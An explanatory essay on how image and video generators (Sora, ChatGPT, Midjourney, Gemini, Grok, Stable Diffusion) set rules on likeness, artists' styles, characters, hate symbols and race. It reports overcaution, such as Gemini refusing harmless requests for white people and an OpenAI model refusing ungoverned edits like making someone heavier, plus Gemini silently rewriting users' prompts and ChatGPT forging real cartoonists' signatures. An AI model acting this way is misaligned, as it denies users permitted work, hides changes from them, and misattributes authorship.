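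The actor Bryan Cranston complained that users had made videos of him in Sora. OpenAI's own rule should have prevented this, because he was alive and had never agreed to appear. On October 20, OpenAI, Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies issued a joint statement. According to MacRumors, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards against copying a voice or likeness without express consent, and it agreed to answer complaints "expeditiously". Cranston thanked the company and said he hoped others would respect "our personal and professional right to manage replication of our voice and likeness".

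Tom's Guide pointed out that OpenAI did not explain what it had changed. The same article described the protection as covering people who had "chosen to opt out", although the statement covered anyone who had not opted in. An actor who had never heard of Sora would be protected only under the opt-in rule. The confusion was understandable, because OpenAI was also revising its rules on copyrighted characters in the same few weeks. Altman promised rights holders more control over those characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2*.

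The two complaints led to different kinds of change. OpenAI already had a rule that covered Cranston's complaint but had failed to enforce it. Its rules allowed the depictions of King until OpenAI changed them for him alone, and it then let other estates request the same change.

Complaints can't explain why OpenAI required consent from living people, because that rule was there at launch. In March 2026, OpenAI said it had made its policies stricter for video than for image generation because of Sora's "greater realism and the addition of motion and audio". This is plausible, since a video can show a person saying things they never said, in their own voice. But a still photograph of a crime is also persuasive, and OpenAI's image models have become much more realistic since it wrote the opt-out rule.

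The law may also have played a part. The news report *OpenAI suspends MLK deepfakes on Sora after ‘disrespectful’ videos* noted that the US has no federal framework protecting a person's likeness. Many states let living people sue over unauthorized use of their image, and some also protect the likenesses of the dead. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, covers AI replicas of dead performers. A company could reasonably expect that an actor's estate would be more likely to sue than a politician shown in a cartoon.

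By March 2026, OpenAI's policy was to block all public figures in Sora except those who used the characters feature. People who used it could decide who was allowed to include them, withdraw that permission, and see every video they appeared in, including other users' unpublished drafts. They could also choose a stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations. OpenAI relied more on trust for private people. A user who wanted to animate a photograph of a friend had to attest that the friend had agreed. These rules ended when OpenAI closed Sora on April 26.

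| Person depicted | ChatGPT images, from March 2025 | Sora, before it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Living adult public figure | Allowed from a written prompt unless the person opts out | Blocked unless the person uses the characters feature |
| Private person in an uploaded photograph | Allowed with the person's explicit consent | Allowed if the user attests to consent |
| Public figure who has died | No separate rule in the March 2025 system card | Estates of the "recently deceased" could ask OpenAI to block the likeness |

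### Midjourney, Google and xAI

Midjourney's best-known rule barred users from making satirical images of Xi Jinping, China's leader, but allowed satire of most other politicians. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Midjourney's founder, David Holz, had defended the rule to users on Discord the year before. He wrote that he wanted to minimize drama, that political satire was not acceptable in China, and that giving people in China access to the technology mattered more than letting users elsewhere make satire.

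Holz's explanation was unusually frank. He gave up jokes about Xi so that people in China could use the tool, and he didn't argue that the pictures would deceive anyone or that Xi deserved protection. The trade has some merit, because access to a creative tool for a very large population could be worth more than one category of joke. But the ban applied to users everywhere, so a user in Ohio lost the ability to mock Xi because of political limits in China. Midjourney could have tried geoblocking, which means switching a function off only for users in certain countries, although Chinese officials might not have been satisfied with a company that still produced the jokes abroad.

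In March 2024, Midjourney also blocked images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The Associated Press found that even a request for the two men shaking hands at a beach triggered a warning. Holz had told users that he enjoyed making Trump pictures but thought it better to pull back during the election. His reason was again mostly practical, because a small company found it easier to ban two names than to judge which pictures of the men were misleading.

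Midjourney had good reason to worry about election disinformation. In a report published that month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, found that Midjourney produced it in 65 percent of test runs, the worst result of any image generator tested. Midjourney already had a policy against such content. But the generators were especially vulnerable to prompts about voting, such as requests for misleading pictures of ballots, and a ban on two candidates' names does not block those prompts. In the NewsGuard test that followed the launch of Grok's image generator, Midjourney still produced usable fakes for 9 of 20 false news stories.

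Google has moved from avoiding images of identifiable people toward a rule against deceptive impersonation. When it let Gemini draw people again in August 2024, after the model had produced historically inaccurate pictures that February, it excluded photorealistic images of identifiable individuals. A year later, it was promoting a new Gemini image model partly for keeping a person's likeness consistent when editing photographs. Google's general policy on prohibited uses of its AI, revised in December 2024, bans impersonating a living or dead person without disclosure in order to deceive, but allows for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds.

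A rule like this relies heavily on labels, because a clearly labeled fake deceives few people. One of the Brennan Center's findings is therefore awkward for Google. Ahmed reported that Gemini put a visible watermark on its images in the spring of 2026 but had stopped by October, a few weeks before the midterms. An invisible watermark can help investigators with the right software, but it doesn't warn people who see the image on their phones.

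xAI was the most permissive of the companies in the Tow Center's test, where the Columbia Journalism Review summed up Grok's restrictions as "anything goes". Sora was at the other end. All six generators faced the same fifteen names, so the spread reflects the companies' choices far more than any shared understanding of what a public figure should have to put up with.

### The argument over opt-out

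Jang wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI's list would allow "anyone who can be depicted by our models to decide for themselves". This is an advantage over Midjourney's approach, in which one person picked the names. But OpenAI's guide offered the form to public figures. If only public figures can use it, someone at OpenAI has to decide who counts as one, which is the kind of judgment Jang wanted to avoid. Opening it to everyone would avoid that, but OpenAI would then have to verify each applicant's identity and work out what to do about people who share a name. A reader commenting on Jang's essay asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

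The more common objection is that an opt-out puts the work on the wrong person. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* described how creative industries had objected that copyright opt-outs leave artists to exclude their work instead of requiring AI companies to ask permission. The argument is at least as strong for likeness. To opt out, people have to know that the model can draw them, find the form, and repeat this for every other company that offers one. They aren't notified when someone makes a picture of them in a private chat.

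The work of opting out also falls more heavily on people without money or agents. TheWrap observed that King's estate had resources and that some talent agencies had sent Sora opt-out notices on behalf of their clients. A local councillor, or a woman who became briefly famous because of a viral video, probably has no agent and may never hear that the opt-out form exists.

Defenders of the opt-out can reasonably reply that the form isn't the only protection, because OpenAI also prohibits sexual, harassing and deceptive images of people who have not opted out. If OpenAI enforces those rules well, the images that remain are mostly harmless or satirical, and the councillor doesn't lose much by not knowing about the form. But NewsGuard's 80 percent figure gives reason to doubt the enforcement.

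An opt-out can also fail the satirists it is meant to help. A president who dislikes being caricatured can submit a form to stop ChatGPT from doing it, and the politicians most sensitive to mockery have the most reason to do so. If the company doesn't publish the list of people who have opted out, users can't find out that this has happened. An opt-in rule would be worse for satirists, because hardly any politician would agree in advance to unflattering pictures, whereas newspapers print caricatures without asking permission.

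The best case for requiring consent is that a photorealistic image or video appears to show something the person did, whereas a caricature is visibly somebody's opinion. Viewers may go on half-believing the fake after someone corrects it. The person who generates it can also be anonymous and make hundreds in an afternoon, while a cartoonist usually signs the work and has an editor. These concerns apply whether or not the target is famous, though a famous person is better able to reply.

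The case for satire is strongest for obvious exaggeration about people in power, while the case for consent is strongest for lifelike pictures of people without power, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's cartoon rule for election scenes uses this difference to reduce the risk of deception without requiring anyone's permission or requiring staff to decide whether a joke is good enough to count as satire. Extending the rule to politicians in general would block some satire that works because it looks like a photograph, but a satirist could still make the point in a drawing.

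It is harder to set rules for depicting dead public figures. Someone making a history lesson has a strong case for showing King's arrest in Birmingham, but Sora's block stopped that video along with the shoplifting ones. If families control these depictions, they can also suppress accurate but unflattering history. If anyone can depict historical figures, the figures' children may come across videos like those Zelda Williams described. Using cartoons doesn't help much, because deception was only part of the complaint. King's daughter would have the same reason to object to a cartoon of him robbing a grocery store, even though it would fool nobody.

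## Why can users ask for a studio's style but not a living artist's?

In March 2025, ChatGPT would redraw a family photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli, but it was supposed to refuse if the user named a living painter. Copyright generally doesn't protect either style, so the law doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI attributed the refusal to concern among artists, but said very little about why the rule doesn't cover studios.

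### The illustrators' complaint

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish artist who has painted fantasy scenes for games such as Dungeons & Dragons. MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (September 2022) reported that people had used his name in about 93,000 prompts. The count came from Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million images and prompts from Stable Diffusion. His name appeared in nearly one in every hundred, while Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared about 2,000 times or fewer.

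These users had found that adding Rutkowski's name to a prompt gave them a more polished picture, and many probably had no particular interest in him. His work was easy for a model to learn from because he had put many good-quality images online with English descriptions. These descriptions help people who use screen readers, and they also linked his name to his pictures in the training data.

Rutkowski searched for his own name to see whether a client had published a piece, and found pictures that carried his name but that he hadn't made. He worried that within a year nobody would be able to find his real work. He didn't blame the users, for whom it was "a cool experiment", but he saw a threat to artists' careers. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator in San Francisco who had found her work in the training data, argued that the problem was also personal, because art is closely tied to the person who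 makes it.

The artists objected that companies had trained models on their pictures without asking, and that users were typing their names to get imitations. A company can quickly block a name, but it can't easily remove a picture from a model already trained on it. Stability AI did neither at first. Carolyn Henderson, who manages her husband's career as a painter, emailed the company to ask it to remove his work, and said it never replied. Its chief technology officer told artists to contact LAION, the separate German nonprofit that had compiled the data.

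### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Two months later, on November 24, 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users found that asking for Rutkowski's style no longer produced anything much like it. "What did you do to greg," one of them wrote, according to The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022).

Many users assumed that Stability AI had deleted artists' pictures from the training data. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, denied this and blamed a change of text encoder, the part of the system that turns a prompt into numbers that guide the image. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported his explanation. The first version of Stable Diffusion had used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on an undisclosed collection of images. The new version used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own data. "OpenAI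 had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," Mostaque wrote. The new encoder therefore had only a weak link between the name "Greg Rutkowski" and a particular kind of picture, even if Rutkowski's work was still in the image model's training data.

This is technically plausible, but it doesn't tell us whether Stability AI welcomed the result. When The Verge asked Mostaque whether the company wanted to avoid legal challenges, he didn't answer. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) called a legal motive "a reasonable assumption". Mostaque also said that the new encoder might make it possible to offer artists an opt-out later, so he clearly had their complaints in mind. The legal risk was real. Ortiz and two other artists sued Stability AI in January 2023, and the picture agency Getty Images also accused it of copyright infringement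 that year.

Stability AI deliberately filtered nude and pornographic images out of its training data because a model that has learned to draw both nudity and children can combine them. You "can't have kids & nsfw [sexual content] in an open model," Mostaque wrote, "so get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw." The argument is strong when applied to a model that people download and run themselves.

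Users complained that the company had "nerfed", or weakened, the model. One called the removal of nudity censorship and argued that the choice should be "in the hands of the end user". The group Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions, and one of its moderators pointed out that an artist's brush isn't blocked from drawing anything. The comparison is imperfect because a brush doesn't let an untrained person convincingly imitate Rutkowski's style in ten seconds.

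Calmer users noted that they could keep using the old version and train the missing material back into the new one. Mostaque encouraged them to add what they wanted, comparing the model to a pizza base. The change therefore gave Rutkowski very little protection. Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that somebody had built a generator specifically for his style after he had asked Stability AI to remove his work.

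Stability AI partly gave in to users within two weeks. The company wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters." The filter for adult content had also removed many harmless pictures of people, which made it harder to generate people. Version 2.1 used a less aggressive filter, but the company kept its decision to exclude adult content. It also said the new version was much better at various art styles.

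### OpenAI's refusal of living artists' styles

OpenAI runs its image models on its own computers, so it can refuse a request without retraining them. With DALL·E 3, in October 2023, it began refusing requests for images in the style of a living artist and added a list of blocked names that it would update as needed. The company explained that imitating artists by name had "raised important questions and concerns within the creative community". OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* claims only that the company made such images less likely.

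OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT went further than its published rule on living artists. Willison (2023) quoted a passage that barred the chatbot from imitating any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old. Its examples were Picasso, who died in 1973, and Frida Kahlo, who died in 1954. ChatGPT could imitate Van Gogh and Klimt because their work was old enough. When it refused, it was supposed to answer "I can't reference this artist" without mentioning the policy.

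ChatGPT was then supposed to replace the artist's name with three adjectives, an artistic movement and the main medium. A request for a cat by Picasso might become a request for a fragmented, angular, colorful cat in a Cubist oil painting. This would help with Rutkowski's search problem, since fewer people would post pictures labeled with his name. It would do much less about competition for work, because a client who wants a cheap picture won't mind that the prompt left out his name if the picture looks right.

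OpenAI kept the rule in March 2025, when it put its new image model into ChatGPT. The system card repeated much of the 2023 wording and called the refusal "a conservative approach with this version", which OpenAI would keep while it learned how the creative community used the tool. This wording suggests that OpenAI might relax the rule later, but the card doesn't specify what evidence would lead the company to do so.

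The refusal fits badly with the rest of that launch. OpenAI was dropping its blanket refusal to depict public figures, and Jang's essay argued against banning whole categories because of hypothetical harms. The essay doesn't mention artists, but refusing to imitate any living artist, whatever the purpose, is also a blanket refusal. As written, it would stop an illustrator from getting a rough draft in her own style. OpenAI let public figures opt out of being depicted but gave artists no way to permit imitation.

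There is still a reasonable case for the rule. The artists who lose work are few and easy to identify, and they bear most of the harm. Users lose little, because they can usually get a similar image by describing the style. But artists have always learned by imitating each other, and nobody asks a human illustrator to stop working in a style because its inventor is alive. Supporters of the rule can answer that speed matters, because a human imitator takes years to learn a style and can paint only so many pictures.

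The rule also doesn't address the artists' larger complaint. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, mentions an October 2024 statement in which more than 47,500 artists condemned the unlicensed use of their work for training. Refusing requests that name an artist was probably one of the easiest concessions OpenAI could have made, because it doesn't involve paying the artist or removing any pictures from the training data.

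### The Studio Ghibli craze

Within two days of the March 2025 launch, users had posted large numbers of pictures on social media in the style of Studio Ghibli, which made *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro*. They uploaded photographs of themselves for ChatGPT to redraw. Altman switched to a Ghibli-style profile picture and joked that he had spent a decade working on AI for this.

OpenAI had not halted the trend, contrary to the headline of Jackson's article. The article relied on the refusal of living artists' styles described in the system card. That rule was already in place when the craze began. OpenAI had dated the card March 25, the day of the launch, and Jackson noted that the same wording had appeared in 2023. The rule also didn't cover studios. An OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site TechCrunch that ChatGPT refused the styles of individual living artists but allowed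 "broader studio styles".

A possible justification is that a studio's style is usually the work of many people over many years, so imitating it doesn't attach a false picture to one person's name. A studio also earns its money from films and merchandise, which a user's redrawn holiday photo doesn't replace. An illustrator who lives on commissions is much more exposed, because the imitation may replace work a client would have paid for.

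Ghibli is a difficult example for this argument because its best-known style is largely that of one man. Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio, directed both of the films named above and was alive when OpenAI launched the tool. Ghibli has also made films that look quite different, such as Isao Takahata's *The Tale of the Princess Kaguya*, which resembles a loose watercolor sketch, but the images people shared widely didn't look like that. If ChatGPT followed the rule literally, it would refuse a prompt naming Hayao Miyazaki but produce a picture in much the same style for one naming Studio Ghibli.

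In a 2016 documentary, Hayao Miyazaki, a co-founder of Studio Ghibli, called AI-generated art "creepy stuff" and said he would never wish to use the technology in his work. His remarks predated ChatGPT and were not about copyright. But if OpenAI protects living artists because they object, it is hard to see why his objection should matter less because he co-founded a studio.

OpenAI could instead have based its rule on whether a style comes mainly from one living person, whatever name the user types. That would be fairer to Miyazaki, but someone would have to decide how much of a studio's look belongs to its founder, and art historians could disagree about that. A list of names is much easier to enforce, and it also let OpenAI allow the most popular use of its new product.

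### Styles, works and characters in copyright law

US copyright law generally protects a specific expression of an idea, not the idea itself, according to an Ars Technica article quoted on Slashdot. Selling a close copy of Rutkowski's 2018 painting *Castle Defense* would probably infringe his copyright, but painting a different castle with the same golden light and brushwork generally would not. If the law let artists own styles, one painter could have stopped others from working in a style such as Impressionism.

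OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists' styles therefore goes beyond what copyright law plainly requires, but it could still reduce the company's legal risk. An artist's name may lead a model to produce something close to one of the artist's pictures, which would be a different legal matter from imitating a style. If the model accepted artists' names, an artist suing the company could also type her own and show the court the result. OpenAI has not given either reason for its refusal.

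A change to ChatGPT's writing rules in July 2026 makes a legal motive look more likely. According to The Next Web (2026), the research outlet No Latency compared 35 responses from five chatbots and found that ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but would still imitate dead ones. Less than two weeks later, Ars Technica found it refusing to imitate either. When asked for a chapter in Stephen King's voice, it offered one with "small-town dread" instead, much as the 2023 instructions had replaced a painter's name with adjectives. Hajdari (2026) reported that the refusals extended to authors dead for decades, such as Ernest Hemingway.

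Concern for living artists can't explain a refusal to imitate Hemingway, but copyright might, because it lasts for decades after an author's death and passes to the heirs. OpenAI was also fighting lawsuits from book authors, one of which cited ChatGPT's "uncanny ability" to generate text similar to copyrighted material. The company did not answer Ars Technica's request for comment, so its motive is a guess. The change applied to prose, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for its rule on images.

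There is a separate dispute over whether companies may train on copyrighted pictures. In 2022, the experts The Verge cited thought training was probably legal in the US but that people could challenge particular uses. Gill Dennis, a British lawyer, told MIT Technology Review that scraping images without consent to train a model could infringe copyright in the UK. An artist could win a copyright claim over training without gaining any right to her style.

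The law protects characters much more strongly than styles. A studio can own SpongeBob SquarePants, but it can't own bright colors and thick outlines in the same way. The best-known lawsuits by Hollywood studios against an image generator focus on characters, even though the studios also have very recognizable house styles. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued in September over characters including Superman and Bugs Bunny.

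### Sora 2 and the studios' characters

OpenAI had tried to stop DALL·E 3 from generating protected characters. The model's 2023 system card describes rewriting or refusing some prompts and describing branded objects in generic terms, while warning that the company could not anticipate every case. OpenAI was much less careful with Sora 2, launched on September 30, 2025. Users could make videos of a studio's characters unless the studio asked OpenAI to block them, but they needed a living person's consent to depict that person.

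Cartoon Brew reported that clips of characters from *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants* quickly filled the app. In one video, quoted in the full title of CNBC's *Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025), an AI version of Altman said, "I hope Nintendo doesn't sue us." Mark Lemley, a copyright scholar at Stanford, told CNBC that many videos of cartoon characters would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot" of lawsuits. He also expected studios to mind losing control over what their characters said and did. A studio that sells a cartoon to small children, for example, has reason to object if a video shows the cartoon's hero swearing or endorsing a politician.

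Studios and talent agencies told their clients to opt out. On October 3, three days after the launch, Altman announced in a blog post that OpenAI would give rights holders "more granular control" over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for likeness but with additional settings. He said many rights holders were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to decide how people could use their characters, "including not at all". He wanted the same standard to apply to everyone.

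Altman also wrote that people were making far more videos than expected, often for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money" from them. He planned to share some of the revenue with rights holders who allowed their characters to appear. The change therefore made commercial sense, since a studio has little reason to sell permission for something users can already do without it. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, the kind of deal Altman had hoped for, but OpenAI closed the app the following April.

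In his post, Altman did not concede that the first rule was wrong or mention the risk of lawsuits. More importantly, he promised something "similar" to an opt-in rule without saying what would happen to the characters of a small studio that never contacted OpenAI. A few days later, the Motion Picture Association, the trade group for the big Hollywood studios, said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility and not the rights holders'.

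Altman presented the reversal as a lesson from experience, writing that the company had discussed the question at length before launch but could now "do more than just theorize". That reason is less convincing here than it would be for a problem that was hard to foresee. Disney and Universal had sued Midjourney over their characters less than four months earlier, so OpenAI could have known before the release that studios would object to unlicensed videos of characters like SpongeBob.

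*After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt out*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, took a more cynical view. It argued that OpenAI had planned the controversy for publicity and that the media "get played like a fiddle". The post inferred this from a pattern of noisy launches, without knowing what the company intended. OpenAI may have started with the rule it preferred and waited to see how hard the studios would push back. Either way, it got several days of attention from characters that other companies had spent decades making popular.

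OpenAI's rules on style and characters looked odd next to each other when Sora 2 launched:

| What the user wanted | Does US copyright generally protect it? | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The style of a living artist | No | ChatGPT refuses, under the system cards of 2023 and 2025 |
| The style of a studio | No | ChatGPT allows it, according to OpenAI in March 2025 |
| A studio's character in a Sora 2 video | Yes | Allowed unless the owner objected, until OpenAI promised owners more control in October 2025 |

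OpenAI refused requests for living artists' styles by default, where the law was weakest, but allowed famous characters in Sora by default, where it was strongest. A rule based on legal risk would do the opposite, as would one that simply favored powerful companies over individuals, at least until the studios complained. Most likely, OpenAI set the rules at different times for different products, each time weighing who was upset against what users wanted to make. Artists had been complaining about the use of their names since 2022, and refusing those names takes little away from users. Blocking every famous character on Sora's first day would have made the app much duller.

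Companies are more likely to change their rules when the people asking are organized. In November 2022, the art website DeviantArt launched its own image generator, DreamUp, and made its members' art available by default for other companies to train on. According to Meyer, the members were outraged, and the site reversed the default the same day. The studios got Altman's promise after three days. Henderson, who wrote to Stability AI on behalf of one painter, never got an answer.

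### Living artists' names in ChatGPT today

Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI would try different approaches to rights holders in Sora and then apply the result "consistently across our products". It is hard to tell whether OpenAI did this for pictures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, published in April, doesn't mention artists' styles or copyright, and neither does its September card for Images 2.5. The September card does say that users can change a picture's style while keeping more of its details.

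ChatGPT may still refuse requests for a living artist's style by name. OpenAI has not announced in either card that this refusal has ended, and the similar refusal for authors became stricter in July 2026. But users can only find out whether ChatGPT will imitate a particular illustrator by trying it, and illustrators have to do the same to learn whether they are still protected.

Even a model that refuses requests for a living artist's style can sign an image with a real artist's name. May (2026) reported in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* that ChatGPT had been signing fake *New Yorker* cartoons with the names of real cartoonists. One, which showed Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, had cartoonist Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER", in the bottom right corner. Many people contribute to a magazine's style, as they do to a studio's, so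 a request for a *New Yorker* cartoon would seem to be allowed. The model has presumably learned that such cartoons have a signature in the corner, so it adds one.

A signed imitation is worse for Loper than an unsigned one, because readers may think that he drew the cartoon and that the joke is his. This is much like what bothered Rutkowski in 2022, when he searched for his name and found other people's pictures. Blocking artists' names wouldn't prevent it if the user typed only the magazine's name, so OpenAI would have to check the finished picture for signatures.

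## When will an image generator draw a hate symbol, a racial feature or a religious figure?

Rules on likeness and copyright protect particular people and companies, who can complain when a picture breaks them. But a picture of a swastika may show nobody, and a cartoon of a prophet may offend millions without depicting anyone alive. To set a rule for such pictures, a company has to decide what they mean and whose offense should count.

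### Hate symbols

In its March 2025 system card, OpenAI allowed hateful symbols "in a critical, educational, or otherwise neutral context", unless the image clearly praised or endorsed an extremist agenda. It kept separate measures against extremist propaganda and recruitment material, with stronger ones for users it believed were under 18. Jang explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that swastikas carry a painful history but also have educational and cultural uses, and that a complete ban could prevent serious discussion.

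The rule is easy to agree with and hard to automate, as three requests for a swastika illustrate.

A teacher asks for a picture of a Nazi rally in Nuremberg for a history lesson. Leaving swastikas off the banners would falsify the scene, so a classifier has to assess whether the picture glorifies the symbol. The Nazis staged their rallies to look magnificent, so even an accurate picture may look admiring. The word "lesson" in the prompt is useful evidence of an educational purpose, but people with other purposes can use it too.

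Another user wants a Buddhist temple in Kyoto with a swastika above the gate. Buddhists, Hindus and Jains used the symbol for many centuries before the Nazis did, so the classifier has to distinguish the religious version from the Nazi one. The Nazi version usually stands on one corner, in black on a white disc, while the one on a Japanese temple usually lies flat, with its arms turned the other way. Direction alone isn't a reliable test, because many Hindu and Jain swastikas turn the same way as the Nazi one. OpenAI's wording fits this case badly because it treats the temple's swastika as a hateful symbol in a neutral context, and Jang's phrase "cultural contexts" fits better.

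The third request is for a party poster. If the party is a present-day neo-Nazi group recruiting members, the system should refuse. But a set designer may need a 1932 Nazi party poster for a street scene in a film, and the two finished posters could be identical. A check of the image alone has to allow both or block both. To tell them apart, the system has to use the conversation and rely on what the user wrote there. OpenAI described its monitor in September 2026 as trained to reason about "prompt intent", so the stated purpose presumably counts. Even a truthful statement of purpose offers limited protection, because anyone who finds the film prop online can reuse it as propaganda.

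Because OpenAI's 2025 rule includes the word "clearly", users get the benefit of the doubt. In August 2024, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on an image from xAI's Grok of Mickey Mouse giving Adolf Hitler the Nazi salute. It is hard to tell from that description whether the picture is a tribute or a joke. Disney made Donald Duck salute Hitler in *Der Fuehrer's Face*, a 1943 cartoon that ridiculed Nazi Germany, and a single frame from it could easily be mistaken for an endorsement. OpenAI's rule should allow an ambiguous picture like the Grok one, at least as far as hate is concerned.

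But people who spread propaganda can avoid openly praising an extremist agenda. The ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, has noted that people use image generators to make camouflaged propaganda. A picture of a village whose rooftops form a swastika at thumbnail size doesn't openly praise anything, and its prompt may not mention the symbol. Adding a swastika to a photograph of a Jewish neighbor's front door doesn't explicitly praise an extremist agenda either, so OpenAI would have to block it under a different rule, as harassment.

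### Eyes and weight

Before the 2025 launch, OpenAI's model had refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". Jang wrote that it did so "without clear guidelines", and that the refusals unintentionally implied that these attributes were offensive. OpenAI decided to allow such requests.

By this account, nobody at OpenAI had written a rule against making people heavier. The model had presumably learned in training to avoid sensitive subjects and extended this to any mention of race or body size. Users couldn't know that, and saw only that a large company's product treated a heavier body as indecent.

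Jang's reasoning about the attributes themselves is convincing. If an image tool will make people thinner but won't make them heavier, that implies being heavy is shameful. The refusal could also hurt the people it was supposed to protect. For example, a Korean American woman whose generated portrait has European eyes might type almost the same request the model refused.

The reasoning doesn't address what people do with the picture. A teenager who makes a classmate look heavier and posts the result in a group chat is bullying her, even though there is nothing shameful about being heavy. The request about eyes is also difficult because Asian people don't share one eye shape. The model could draw the slanted eyes of an old racist caricature, so the company would have to check the finished picture as well as the request.

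These cases fall under OpenAI's other rules, which prohibit harassment and require consent for edits to photographs of real people. But OpenAI's software can't verify whether the person pictured agreed. The 2025 change therefore removed an insulting refusal and moved the harder judgment to rules that depend on facts outside the conversation.

### Google's pause on pictures of people

Google added an image generator to its Gemini assistant at the start of February 2024, and within about three weeks had to stop it from drawing people.

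The trouble started when users posted Gemini's pictures on social media. They included Black Founding Fathers of the United States, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Gemini also often blocked requests for images of white people. Conservative commentators and others accused Google of bias against white people. The criticism soon spread to Gemini's written answers. Elon Musk shared one in which Gemini wrote that it was "difficult to say definitively" whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm.

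Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, apologized on February 23. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), he explained that Google had tuned the feature to avoid earlier problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted the feature to work for users around the world. He wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

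He said Google's tuning to show a range of people had failed to account for "cases that should clearly not show a range". He also said the model had, over time, become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

The first fault plausibly explains the soldier and the Founding Fathers, because a preference for variety that suits pictures of dog walkers is wrong for a group whose members are a matter of historical record. Raghavan's explanation of the second fault is vaguer. He wrote that the model wrongly treated harmless prompts as sensitive, but a model doesn't usually become more cautious unless somebody changes its training, its instructions or the filters around it. He didn't say which of these had changed, or why requests for white people failed so often.

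Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was blunter in a note to staff the following Tuesday. He wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", called this "completely unacceptable", and promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, a better launch process and more thorough testing. Pichai used the critics' word, "bias", where Raghavan had described wrong answers, and he also addressed Gemini's written responses.

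Pichai hoped to relaunch the service within weeks, but pictures of people took six months to return. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announcement to August 28. Google at first offered the feature only to paying subscribers and only in English, according to its *New in Gemini*. The feature still excluded identifiable people, minors, and excessively violent or sexual scenes. Google credited technical improvements, better tests and "clear product principles". In the announcement, it didn't explain these principles or how Gemini would choose the race and sex of people when users didn't specify them.

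### Filling in what the user left out

The Gemini dispute is the clearest case of a behavioral default in image generators, because it was about details that users hadn't requested. A person who typed "a German soldier in 1943" hadn't specified the soldier's skin color, so the software had to choose one.

Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Gemini automatically added qualifiers to users' prompts, such as "nurse, male" and "nurse, female", to make the images more diverse (The Edge Malaysia, 2024). Google didn't tell users about this, so when they got a picture they hadn't expected, they had no way of knowing that the software had changed their prompt.

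Raghavan accepted that a specific request should override a default. He wrote that a prompt for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce what it describes. Gemini broke this principle when it refused to draw white people, because users couldn't override the refusal by being more specific. The female pope it drew came from a bad default, but the refusals worked more like a hard rule, which Google said it had never wanted.

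If Google had left the prompts alone, the model would have copied the imbalances in its training data. OpenAI's March 2025 card gives an idea of the result. The company tested prompts for a single person that didn't specify sex or race, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". DALL·E 3 drew men 86 percent of the time and white people 90 percent of the time, and it drew almost no Black people. The 2025 model drew men 79 percent of the time, white people 67 percent and Black people 19 percent. Even the newer figures don't reflect the world well, since roughly half of all happy people are presumably women.

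OpenAI wrote that there was no single correct balance and that its choices might not match the population of any particular region. It eventually wants to fit these details to the user's location. That would probably improve many pictures, since a user in Nairobi who asks for a doctor would mostly see Black doctors. But the company would still have to decide whether the pictures should match the country's doctors, who may be mostly men, or its whole population. It could also ask every user to specify these details, but few people want to answer questions before getting a simple picture.

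OpenAI also tested for Gemini's mistake. It used prompts about groups whose appearance is well known, including "the founding fathers", and the pictures matched that appearance 92 percent of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97 percent for the 2025 model. If a user specifies a person's race or sex, OpenAI expects the model to comply even when the result is historically inaccurate. A user can therefore ask for a Black George Washington, as in the musical *Hamilton*, but a prompt that says only "George Washington" should produce his historical likeness.

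The affair was still shaping policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It said that "one major AI model" had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings because its makers had put diversity ahead of accuracy. The order didn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* traced the examples to Gemini and to Meta's image tool, Imagine.

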